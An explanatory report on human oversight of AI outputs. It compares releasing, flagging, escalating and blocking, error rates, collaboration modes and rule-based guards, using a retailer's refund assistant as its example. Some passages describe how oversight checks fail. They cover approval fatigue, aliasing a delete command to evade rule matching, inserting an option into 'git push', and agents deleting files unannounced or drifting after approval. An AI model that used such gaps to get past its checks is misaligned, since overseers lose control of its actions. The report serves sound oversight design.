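# Human oversight of AI outputs: when to flag, escalate or block, and how the choice depends on the mode of human-AI collaboration

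## Releasing, flagging, escalating and blocking an AI output

Human oversight of AI means monitoring what an AI system produces and stepping in when something goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. "Deliberate" means that someone has the job, the training and a position in the organisation that lets them do it. They judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe, which is a stricter test than whether a person is involved in the process.

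An output is anything an AI system produces that can take effect: a text, a score, a recommendation, a decision, or an action by an AI agent (a program that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps). Organisations that make heavy use of AI produce far more outputs than their staff can read, so they have to sort them into those to release, flag, escalate or block.

Suppose a retailer's AI assistant handles 10,000 refund requests a day and gets 2% of them wrong. Each day it makes 200 wrong decisions, paying some customers who have no claim and refusing others who have a good one. The figures are invented, but the set-up is ordinary. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), an AWS product announcement, describes agents that look up an order, process the refund and update the customer's record with no employee involved. Amazon extended its customer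 service agents again on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Yet OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should involve a person until confidence in the agent has grown. A retailer therefore has to decide which refunds need a person and what that person should be able to do.

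### The four responses

Two questions separate the responses. Does the output take effect before a person decides on it? And who can reverse it?

| Response | What happens | Effect before a person decides? | Who can reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The output takes effect without a human decision on it | Yes | Anyone with authority who later discovers the error |
| Flag | The output takes effect and carries a mark for attention or later review | Yes | The reviewer, as far as the effect is reversible |
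| Escalate | The output waits until a person with authority decides | No | The person deciding, before anything has happened |
| Block | An automatic check stops the output | No, and nobody decides at that moment | Someone with authority to lift the block, if the case ever reaches them |

In one example, a customer asks for an $80 refund on a pair of boots 33 days after the order shipped. The shop allows refunds for 30 days, but the customer writes that the parcel spent a week in transit. The AI assistant decides to give the refund.

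If the retailer releases that decision, the $80 goes to the customer's card within moments and no employee sees the case. If it flags the decision, the $80 is still paid, but the case goes into a queue with the note "outside the 30-day window", and an employee reads it the next morning. She can ask for the money back, or let the refund stand and fix the rule. If the retailer escalates the decision, it holds the $80 and tells the customer that a colleague will reply. An employee with authority over refunds then approves or refuses the payment. Under a block, a fixed rule stops any payment after day 30, whatever the customer wrote about the parcel, and the customer can get the refund only if a complaint reaches somebody who can lift the block.

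In everyday speech, "flag it for review" can mean either flagging or escalating, but the two have different consequences when the reviewer is off sick. A flagged refund has already gone out, so any error stands until someone checks it. An escalated refund is held until someone reviews it, which delays every customer in the queue, including those with valid claims.

The timing also determines whether the human has any power. When an agent has committed an irreversible action before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, draws the line at the "action commit", the moment a step takes effect outside the agent. The company loses little by stopping an action before that moment.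 Afterwards it has to compensate for the action, which is sometimes impossible, as with a sent email. The design therefore sorts actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the last group. An $80 refund is partly compensable, because the retailer can ask for the money back but the customer may have spent it.

Real systems mix and blur the four responses. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common patterns: asking a person before every consequential action, showing a person the results afterwards, and letting the agent run until a risk signal halts it. The first and third are both escalation, but differ in how many actions have to wait. The second is a flag if the results are already live, and an escalation if they wait for someone to confirm them. Besides escalation, the five-plane design includes modifying an action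 before it goes ahead and narrowing the agent's permissions. A check could cut an excessive refund down to the price of the boots and then let it through. The design also lets a more authorised agent settle an escalated case. This may be sensible, but it isn't human oversight of that output, because no person decides.

### Four measures of error

Oversight needs some way to pick out the outputs that deserve attention, and any such method will make mistakes. Suppose the retailer installs an automatic check that marks suspicious refund decisions.

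The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that a check stops or marks. If the check marks 490 of the 9,800 correct decisions, its false positive rate is 5%. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the check lets through. If 50 of the 200 wrong decisions pass unmarked, the miss rate is 25%.

Even at those rates, the check flags 490 correct decisions and 150 wrong ones, so about 77% of the 640 decisions the reviewer sees are fine. Errors are rare, so 5% of the many correct decisions is more than 75% of the few wrong ones. People often read "a 5% false positive rate" as "5% of the alarms are false", but here the true share is about fifteen times as large.

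The human reviewers' catch rate is the share of bad outputs sent to them that they stop or correct. If they correct 120 of the 150 wrong decisions they review, their catch rate is 80%. Reviewers see only the errors that the check sends them, so the two rates multiply. The check sends them 75% of the errors and they catch 80% of those, so together they correct 60%. That leaves 80 wrong refund decisions a day uncorrected. The 80% catch rate is a doubtful assumption that would need to be tested against data on real reviewers.

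Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its outputs that are correct. Suppose the assistant marks 1,000 decisions "90% sure". If 900 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 800 are right, it is overconfident, and a retailer that releases everything marked 90% will let through 200 errors instead of the 100 it planned for. Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If the assistant marked all 10,000 requests "98% sure" and got 200 wrong, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help the retailer find those 200 errors.

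The harm a mistake does depends on the response the check triggers. A false positive that flags an output wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, while one that blocks it leaves a customer's valid claim unpaid.

### Single outputs and the whole system

Some failures are invisible when reviewers read outputs one at a time. Suppose the retailer extends its return window from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates the assistant, so its error rate rises from 2% to 4%. Each refusal looks like a correct application of the rule when read alone, and the problem appears only when someone counts refusals across many outputs.

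Gaube and colleagues build their framework around this difference in scale. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. An oversight layer surrounds it, with its own people, tools and rules. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool to search head scans for bleeding. Radiologists and emergency doctors use the tool to make diagnoses, while a senior radiologist audits decisions and clinical safety officers monitor the tool's performance over time. Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into three parts.

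Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they arise, such as when a radiologist corrects an error in the AI-written report on one patient. For the retailer, this layer consists of flags and escalations, where an employee decides about the boots.

Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many outputs, and its remedies are retraining the system, redesigning it or changing the work around it. In the hospital, a system designer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance after it goes into use. The retailer could monitor its system quite cheaply by having an employee read 500 randomly chosen decisions a week. At the usual error rate of 2%, she should find about 10 errors. Chance alone will rarely push that count above 16, so a week with 20 is good evidence that something has changed. The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg also allows for sampling, saying that monitoring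 can cover every output or only selected samples. Her talk appears in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' record of the 2025 seminar from which the framework grew.

Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital compliance officer might use patients' reports to order retraining. Gaube and colleagues describe this layer, too, as real-time monitoring, which fits poorly with their example because patients' reports accumulate slowly. In practice, the compliance layer probably differs from the systemic one more in authority than in speed, since a compliance officer can insist on retraining that an engineer may only recommend.

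The layers describe roles, and one person can fill several. In each layer, the overseer repeats the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. An intervention can also cross from one layer to another. For example, a refund clerk who sees the assistant wrongly refuse four refunds in one morning over the same return rule can correct those cases herself, but she can't repair the assistant, so she needs someone to report the problem to.

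On this account, monitoring is a signal detection task in which the overseer collects imperfect cues until they justify stepping in. A cue must be available, and she must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the case of the boots, the delivery date has to be on her screen, she has to look at it, and she has to know whether the 30 days run from shipping or from delivery. She then needs the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is still feasible. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control where people carry the responsibility without that power, as when a clerk answers for refunds but sees them only after the money has left.

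The framework is conceptual. A planning template based on it has been tried out in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers. This is decent evidence that the template helps people find gaps at the planning stage, but it doesn't show how many more errors they would catch.

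AI agents strengthen the case for reviewing more than individual outputs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, because an agent takes many intermediate steps and may, for example, edit or delete files without telling anyone. An agent could issue the correct refund but damage the customer's record in the process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent running for long periods may stop behaving as it did when someone approved it, and recommends detecting this drift without relying on the agent's own reports. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its guidance on agents, calls for both human approval at checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of the human oversight itself.

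### Why neither extreme works

If a retailer reviewed none of its assistant's outputs, 200 errors a day would add up to 73,000 a year. Customers who were wrongly refused will complain, but most of those who were wrongly paid won't. A company that relies on complaints will conclude that its assistant is too strict, loosen it, and pay out more money by mistake. Testing before launch doesn't remove the need for review, because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance all the action sequences open to a flexible agent.

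The first problem with reviewing every output is the time it takes. At two minutes a request, 10,000 requests take 333 hours, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts, so the retailer would need much of the staff the assistant was supposed to relieve. Each reviewer would read 240 requests a day, about five of them wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues doubt that reviewers would stay attentive enough to find those five. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who answer one approval request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise states that very frequent or hurried requests lower both the quality of review and the benefit of delegating. For agents on long tasks, reviewing everything is not feasible at all, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction".

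Sending more of an AI's actions to a human reviewer can make the result less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, which are programs that screen a coding agent's actions. One sends a reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. Once the model includes the reviewer's fatigue, the guard that escalates more can give the less safe result. These are modelling results on real scored data, with no human reviewers in the experiment, so they show that this reversal can happen but not at what workload it would begin for an actual refund clerk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about staffing. With a fixed number of reviewers, reviewing everything appears to treat cases equally but gives each one less scrutiny. The retailer's 42 reviewers could instead spend their 333 hours on the 640 decisions the check had marked, at half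 an hour each, or, more plausibly, the retailer could employ only three reviewers.

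## Collaboration modes and the oversight each one allows

A flag is useful only if someone can notice it, and an escalation only if someone can answer it. Both depend on the collaboration mode, the standing division of work between person and AI, which determines who acts by default. For example, one refund clerk may write every decision herself with the assistant's help, while another glances at a dashboard twice a day. The second clerk may never see a warning that would help the first.

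### Five roles for the person

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role each leaves to the user. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that has to ask before each step has little autonomy, while a simple calculating program that runs unsupervised in the background has a lot. To compare the roles, they change only the user's role while keeping the same agent and the same request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

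An **operator** plans the work herself and calls on the agent when she wants help. She chooses which reports to read, and the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page or completes a line of code. The agent may propose an action, but carries it out only after she agrees.

A **collaborator** shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and she edits it, keeping the data analysis for herself and leaving the reading to the agent. They work in parallel and can put their findings in a shared document. She can take over the agent's task at any moment, for example if it starts inventing references.

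A **consultant** advises while the agent leads. The agent asks her which literature to explore and whether its sources look reliable. She can comment, pause the agent and ask it to redo a step, but she may not be able to edit its work or take over.

The agent contacts an **approver** only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. The approver can list in advance which actions require approval. The agent might ask a consultant what the final report should contain, but would ask an approver only to confirm or reject a format it had already chosen.

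An **observer** can read the activity logs and stop everything with an emergency off-switch, but can't correct individual steps. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this mode may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions they give are closed test environments and material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

The labels are easy to misread because some schemes name the AI's role instead of the person's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, reproduces an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which "AI as a consultant" works only when a human invokes it. The person in that arrangement is closest to Feng's operator, so a supplier who promises "consultant mode" could mean that either the AI or the person is the consultant.

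Feng and colleagues use "user" to mean whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. The retailer's customer is the user in this sense, but an employee is responsible for the result, and the employee's role is the one that matters for oversight.

A single product can also run in several modes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied the five levels to 30 commercial agents, using only public information. It classifies the user of ChatGPT's chat interface at levels ranging from operator, for plain question answering, to approver, for web actions. With HubSpot's Breeze agents, a person is closely involved in designing a workflow, but the agents can then run on automatic triggers with nobody involved. A company therefore has to choose the mode for each kind of action rather than for the whole product. The Index found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. It found no documented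 stop option for four agents that act autonomously, so buyers couldn't tell from the documentation whether an observer could even stop them.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies a person's role by what happens if she does nothing. She is a *gate*, or "human in the loop", if the process can't produce an effective output without her contribution. She is a *switch*, or "human on the loop", if the process produces outputs by default but she can step in to prevent, change or override them. European rules on automated decisions depend partly on the same distinction.

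Suppose the clerk takes a half-hour lunch break. If the retailer's 10,000 daily requests arrive evenly around the clock, about 210 come in while she is away. Those customers have to wait for her to return if she acts as a gate. If she acts as a switch, the decisions take effect during her break, and at a 2% error rate about four of them are wrong.

The four responses can be distinguished fairly well by the role they give a human reviewer. Escalation holds a particular output until the reviewer decides on it, while a flag lets the output through but leaves the reviewer able to intervene. Blocking and releasing don't need a reviewer at that moment.

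Whether someone is a gate depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes, and has no real-time control over emergency braking. Similarly, if an approver at the retailer must sign refunds above $500, she is a gate for those refunds. She is a switch for smaller refunds only if she has a way to monitor them and intervene.

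A *synchronous* switch is a person who watches in real time and can stop an output before it takes effect. An *asynchronous* switch is a person who reads the logs afterwards, daily or weekly, and changes how the system behaves from then on. An employee who reads 500 random refund decisions a week is one example. Baum and Laux say little about roles that fall somewhere between the two, such as a clerk who reads a flagged refund the next morning and asks for the money back. She is too late to prevent the payment, but she corrects that one case.

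An *anticipatory* switch is a person who sets limits before the assistant runs, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price. She judges the range of decisions the assistant may make, not the individual decisions within it. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement only if she can inspect how the limits work in practice and revise them, because a limit that nobody can revisit is just part of the design. They expect this form of involvement to stay workable for agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow.

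One of the paper's borderline cases doesn't quite fit its own definitions. The paper treats decisions "released only after batch review" as a slow kind of synchronous switch, because the reviewer can still act before anything takes effect. But if no decision is released until the reviewer has finished, she is a gate. She would be a switch if the batch were released at a set time whether or not she had reviewed it.

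### Approval and veto on the older automation scale

Engineers ranked degrees of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later refined the scale. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts alone.

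At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves", while at level 6 it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The two could look almost identical on a screen, with a proposed refund and a button or two beneath it. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role still differs in kind, because approval is a gate and a veto window is a switch. If the human doesn't respond, the refund goes through at level 6 but not at level 5.

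Suppose the assistant proposes a $4,000 refund under a veto window, which gives the clerk ten minutes to object. If she is on the phone, her screen has frozen, or the notification went to a former colleague, the refund goes through anyway. Under an approval rule, the customer would have to wait until someone approved it. A veto window is therefore a flag raised before the output takes effect, not an escalation, because the output doesn't wait for a person to decide.

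That can still be the better choice where delay does harm and mistakes are easy to undo. The danger is that a company with a long approval queue will replace approval with a ten-minute veto window and still call it "human review". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, treats a similar distinction as its most important one, between a person who approves each action and a person who sets limits and supervises. It attributes most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion over which role the term refers to.

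### What each response does in each mode

No standard specifies which response to use in each mode. The table below is inferred from Feng and colleagues' roles, Baum and Laux's test, and the definitions of flag, escalate and block. Nobody has tested the table as a whole.

| Mode | The person's position | Flag | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Gate for every output | Directs her attention within work she is already reading | Brings in a second, more expert or senior person | Stops actions that even she may not order |
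| Collaborator | Gate for her own tasks, switch for the agent's | Shows her which part of the agent's work to check and edit | Hands the task to her | Keeps the agent out of tasks reserved for people |
| Consultant | Gate where the agent waits for advice, switch in between | Raises a doubt she can answer with a comment or a pause | Puts an open question to her before the agent goes on | Holds the limits between consultations |
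| Approver | Gate for escalated outputs only | Reaches nobody unless someone has the job of reading flags | Main control: she decides before anything happens | Stops actions that no approver may allow |
| Observer | Switch at most | Main source of information, usually after the effect | Unavailable: an output that waits for a person has left this mode | Main protection, with limits set in advance |

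An operator already sees every output, so a flag can only direct her attention, for example by highlighting the delivery date in a draft reply about a late order of boots. Escalating a case to her adds nothing, because she would decide it anyway. Escalation is useful when the case goes to someone with more knowledge or authority, such as a fraud specialist.

A collaborator edits the agent's refund letter herself, while a consultant has to ask the agent for the change and then check that it understood her. A consultant's answers can also affect more cases than she expects. If the agent asks her in the morning whether courier delays excuse a late return and she says yes, it may apply that answer to several hundred customers by the evening. It would help if the agent flagged cases that fit her answer badly, such as a parcel that arrived one day late and was returned two months later.

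When the human is an approver, most of the risk shifts to the rule for selecting which actions she sees. If the retailer escalates only refunds above $500, a customer can collect ten refunds of $400, or $4,000 in total, without her seeing any of them, however accurately she judges the cases she does review. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

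Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate two ways of stopping for a person. A checkpoint is a fixed pause at a given step, whatever the agent has produced. An escalation, in their terms, is a pause that the agent starts itself when it is unsure, though both are escalation in the wider sense because both hold the output for a decision. Only a checkpoint still works when the agent is confidently wrong. In one of their examples, a public body uses AI to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. Its designers considered having an expert approve every email, but dropped the idea as the classifier became more accurate. Now only low-confidence items wait for an expert, so staff approve the doubtful cases and observe the rest. Safin and Balta give no error rates, so it is unclear how many confident mistakes go out.

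An observer may be too slow to intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, and so had more power than Feng's observer. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified them for most of that time. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had also been looking down, so the late warning wasn't the only failure, but even an attentive driver could have done very little in response to it.

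In observer mode, an automatic check has to stop prohibited actions. Safin and Balta describe "tool fencing", which builds a limit into the tool itself, so that a payment tool would reject a refund over the limit regardless of the model's output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the term "action envelope" for the set of actions that an accountable person has authorised in advance. If the organisation can undo these actions quickly enough, the machine takes them at full speed and people audit them afterwards. Actions outside the envelope need approval first, and the machine can't take them at all if they can't be delayed for approval.

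Definitions of the observer vary, which affects the last row of the table. Feng and colleagues give the observer logs and an off-switch, while Safin and Balta's observer reviews flagged exceptions and can intervene. Safin and Balta's observer could therefore reverse a single bad refund, but Feng and colleagues' observer would have to shut down the whole assistant to stop the next one.

### Three refund decisions in five modes

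The retailer has three decisions to make. The first is whether to issue a $40 refund, which it can afford to lose. The second is whether to issue a $4,000 refund on a sofa, where getting the money back would mean a dispute. The third is whether to close the account of a customer whose returns the assistant has classed as possibly fraudulent, which would permanently delete her order history and store credit. One reasonable set of choices follows.

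| Mode | $40 refund | $4,000 refund | Account closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Clerk decides, with a flag on any odd detail | Clerk prepares it, then escalates to a manager | Escalate to the fraud team |
| Collaborator | Agent pays, and flags unusual cases to the clerk | Agent gathers the evidence and escalates to the clerk | Block the agent; clerk takes the case to the fraud team |
| Consultant | Agent pays under a policy the clerk has agreed | Agent escalates with an open question: pay, refuse or inspect? | Block the agent; it may only report its suspicion |
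| Approver | Release, with some flags for a separate reviewer | Escalate for approval | Escalate to a fraud specialist |
| Observer | Release, with a cap for each customer and each hour | Block | Block |

A wrong $40 refund costs little, so nobody should spend long on it, but many of them can add up to a large loss. If a fault makes the assistant pay $40 on every request and the observer checks her dashboard every half hour, about 210 refunds, or some $8,300, could go out before she notices. Even the smallest case therefore needs a cap in the observer row.

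With only an observer, the retailer must either pay the $4,000 refund without anyone's approval or block it. If it blocks the refund, the customer with the broken sofa gets nothing until someone responds to her complaints. A better solution is to put large refunds in approver mode and leave small ones in observer mode. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes autonomy as something operators can set for each task and tool, so this split shouldn't be hard to build. Companies can also move an action from one mode to another as they learn how well the assistant handles it.

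Extra approval for the account closure helps less than it seems to. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility is a property of the action, whoever authorised it. A manager's approval won't restore a deleted order history. They suggest "write staging", where the agent writes to a provisional record and the official one changes only at a later step. The retailer could let the assistant suspend an account for 14 days and have a person decide whether to delete it. A wrong suspension still annoys an honest customer, but the retailer can undo it, so promptly flagging the suspension to the fraud team might be enough oversight for that step.

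### How published schemes compare

The closest official counterpart is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which reduces Feng's roles to four by dropping the consultant. When the agent proposes and a human operates, the human reviews and approves every action. When they collaborate, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment. When the agent operates and a human approves, the agent stops for approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. When the human observes, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later. IMDA's collaborating agent would need approval to pay even $40, whereas in the table above it can pay that without approval. IMDA's version is safer for a new system, but it would send the clerk thousands of small payments to approve each day, which could cause approval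 fatigue.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) chooses the mode of collaboration according to risk. It rates how much a model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, then combines the two ratings in a three-by-three grid to find the risk. The highest risk calls for a "human in command", the middle range for a human in the loop and the lower range for a human on the loop. A bank's loan approvals rate high on both measures, so a loan officer makes the final decision. Appointment scheduling at a clinic rates medium for influence and low for seriousness, so staff only monitor it.

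This is a sensible way to decide how much protection a decision needs, but the categories overlap. The loan officer "in command" and the school counsellor "in the loop" both have to act before anything happens, so both are gates. Kandikatla and Radeljić put credit approval in the loop in one passage and in command in another. They also want human confirmation, or strict human authority, for collision avoidance in self-driving cars. But the categories don't account for how much time a person has to act. A high-risk decision may leave no time for a gate, as with the Uber driver's 0.2 seconds.

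*Builder, Defender, Breaker* rates each action by the harm if it goes wrong, how quickly someone can undo it, whether a competent person has time to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. A security system may block a suspicious internet address without human approval because the block is temporary. Scanning a live system for weaknesses needs approval for each target, and changing the limits always needs a person. The framework covers software security and reports no experiment, but its reasoning applies reasonably well to refunds.

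The same level number means different things in different schemes. Level 3 makes the person a consultant in Feng's scheme, but makes the AI a collaborator in Morris's. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, it means the machine acts within set limits and a person can veto. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which ranks agents by what an organisation allows them to do, uses level 3 for agents that carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, and whose actions need approval, a way to be reversed or some mitigation. Requiring "level 3 autonomy" in a contract therefore specifies very little. It would be more useful to state, for each kind of action, what happens if nobody responds.

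### When the user is also the overseer

A clerk who works with an AI assistant all day is often the only person who could notice its mistakes. She needs it to get through her queue, but her employer also expects her to distrust it. Baum and Laux see no logical problem in one person serving as both gate and overseer, but they think the roles conflict because a gate is part of the process that an overseer is supposed to look at from outside. Familiarity helps her spot oddities, but the wish to finish and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, make her less likely to catch them.

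Long use of an AI system may also change how a person judges cases. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. Their example is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. Over time, the system's predictions have reshaped her idea of what a patient in danger looks like, and she still thinks in its terms when she overrides it. A clerk who learned to recognise fraud from the assistant's marks would probably miss the frauds the assistant misses. The argument rests on plausible cases, and Baum and Laux don't measure how strong the effect is or how quickly it sets in.

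One of their two remedies is to give somebody else a separate view, at the systemic or compliance layer. At the retailer, that person could be the auditor who reads 500 randomly selected decisions a week, as long as she doesn't use the assistant or report to the manager responsible for the queue.

The other remedy is to design the tool so that it shows when the reviewer and the machine disagree. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. For the $4,000 refund, the clerk would read the claim and enter "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the assistant's proposal. If the two differed, the case would go to a manager. This uses up much of the time the assistant was meant to save, so it suits large refunds and account closures better than $40 refunds. Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the tension.

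### Whether a routine sign-off is oversight

Critics think a mandatory signature is very weak evidence of human oversight, though many companies would cite it as proof. Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by how far a person's answer can shape the result. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, they call it "trivial monitoring". If it offers several routes, the driver has meaningful influence at the end, and if the driver and the planner work out the journey together, the driver has influence throughout. They think a person who can only say "proceed" or "halt" is especially prone to fatigue, to automation bias and to lacking the courage to stop anything.

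Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without specifying what the human does, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound clean. They advise asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

Baum and Laux ask whether the output needs the person, so they count any mandatory signature as a gate, however routine. Chiodo and colleagues seem to contradict them because they ask instead whether the person can change what the output contains. The refund needs a yes-or-no signature, but the person signing can't change what it contains.

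Baum and Laux accept most of the objection. Like Gaube and colleagues, they expect an overseer to be prepared and able to step in, so a person who approves everything is a gate but not an overseer. They go further and define oversight as a switch role, so even a careful approver, when acting as a gate, is doing part of the work rather than overseeing it. That definition seems too strict for practical purposes, because a manager who refuses a bad $4,000 refund has prevented the loss whether or not she counts as an overseer.

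The best reply to the critics is that human approval can be made an effective check. It already has one advantage, which is that nothing happens while the approver is away, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves call the power to halt a crucial safety role. The approver usually lacks time, evidence or an option besides approving and rejecting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", which lets the person change the details of an action or add context before it runs. With return of control, a manager could reduce the $4,000 refund to $900 for the one damaged section of the sofa.

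Records can show whether she is really reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. If 2% of the refunds on her screen are mistaken and she has approved 1,000 in a row, she has approved about 20 bad ones. Even if she refuses a few, she might be refusing the wrong ones, so the framework also recommends adding known errors to the queue and counting how many she stops.

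## Rules and scores that sort outputs

An approver can refuse a bad refund only if she sees it, so the system has to pick out the bad ones from the day's 10,000. Most systems combine fixed rules, which cover how much harm an output could do, with scores, which estimate how likely it is to be wrong. The retailer needs both, because a person should check a $4,000 refund even if the assistant is very probably right, and may need to check a doubtful $40 refund even though little money is at stake.

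### Rules about consequences

A consequence rule sorts outputs by what they would do, regardless of the model's confidence. The main factors are whether anyone can undo the effect, how much money moves, how many people the output affects and whether data leaves the organisation.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores a company's agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, several of which measure consequences. On reversibility, 1 means fully reversible, 2 partly reversible, and 3 irreversible or cascading. "Blast radius" ranges from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public, and action authority from read-only access to carrying out full transactions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, however low the other scores are. The framework also averages the scores, but under its published rules the average never changes the tier. An average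 of 1.5, the threshold for medium risk, requires at least one score of 2 or higher, and one such score already makes the agent at least medium risk.

ARC rates whole systems, which is too coarse for sorting outputs. The refund assistant carries out payments, so it scores 3 for action authority and everything it does falls in the highest tier, including the $40 refunds. The retailer has to ask the same questions about each output. It might escalate every refund above $500, block payments to a card that didn't pay for the order, and block any message that would send one customer's address to another.

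Some rules should settle a case, and others should only contribute evidence. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenWall, a guard for personal AI agents that uses both kinds. A hard rule can stop an output without further review. One hard rule covers destructive or irreversible acts with no sign of authorisation, and its examples include refunds and cancellations. Soft rules pass their findings to a model, which decides what to do. Bank details and unclear recipients fall under soft rules, which makes sense because bank details also appear in many legitimate refunds.

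A rule about data leaving the organisation needs a list of what counts as inside it. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, that list starts with only the folder the agent is working in and the code repositories connected to it. Every other destination counts as external until the organisation adds it. A new installation will therefore block some harmless uploads to the organisation's own servers.

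### What fixed rules miss

Many rules match the text of an output, so they can miss an action that is written in a different way. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, gives the example of a command that stores the name of the delete program under another name and then uses that second name to run it. AgentTrust, a program that screens agents' actions, undoes nine kinds of disguise before it applies its 170 rules. Rules can also miss commands that aren't disguised. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, doesn't match if the agent puts an option between the two words.

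Even the exact text of a command may not reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two software projects in which an agent proposes the same command to clear out temporary files and rebuild the program. In one project the command does only that, but in the other it calls a script that also deletes the source code and its history. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way and paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command. With no check at all, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With CARE, a rule-based checker that passes unclear cases to a model, 69.6% did. The retailer would have the same problem if its "close ticket" function also cancelled the customer's store credit.

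Rules for single outputs also miss harmful sequences. An agent may read a file of passwords, convert it to another format and send the result to an outside address, and each step can look routine. AgentTrust keeps a history of each session and checks it for seven such patterns. In a simpler case, ten $400 refunds each fall below a $500 limit, but a running total for each customer would catch them.

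### Stated confidence and repeated answers

The easiest score to obtain is the model's own stated confidence, but a company should first find out how the score is set. Yang assigns AgentTrust's confidence values from a fixed table: 0.97 if the program has found a dangerous sequence, 0.95 if both a risk pattern and a rule match, 0.80 if only one of them does, and 0.60 if nothing does. A company that escalated everything below 0.7 would therefore escalate only the actions in which the program had found nothing suspicious.

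In TokenWall, a small language model rates its own uncertainty from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues describe these ratings as judgements against a rubric, not probabilities. If the small model had decided alone, none of the 10 attacks with uncertainty ratings below 0.2 would have succeeded, but 16 of the 21 rated between 0.2 and 0.4 would have, as would 28 of the 41 rated between 0.4 and 0.6. The model was therefore wrong about three times in four when it was fairly confident, and slightly less often when it was less confident. The sample is small and contains only attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how often a confident verdict is right on ordinary outputs. Still, the results show that a company shouldn't release outputs just because the model reports low uncertainty.

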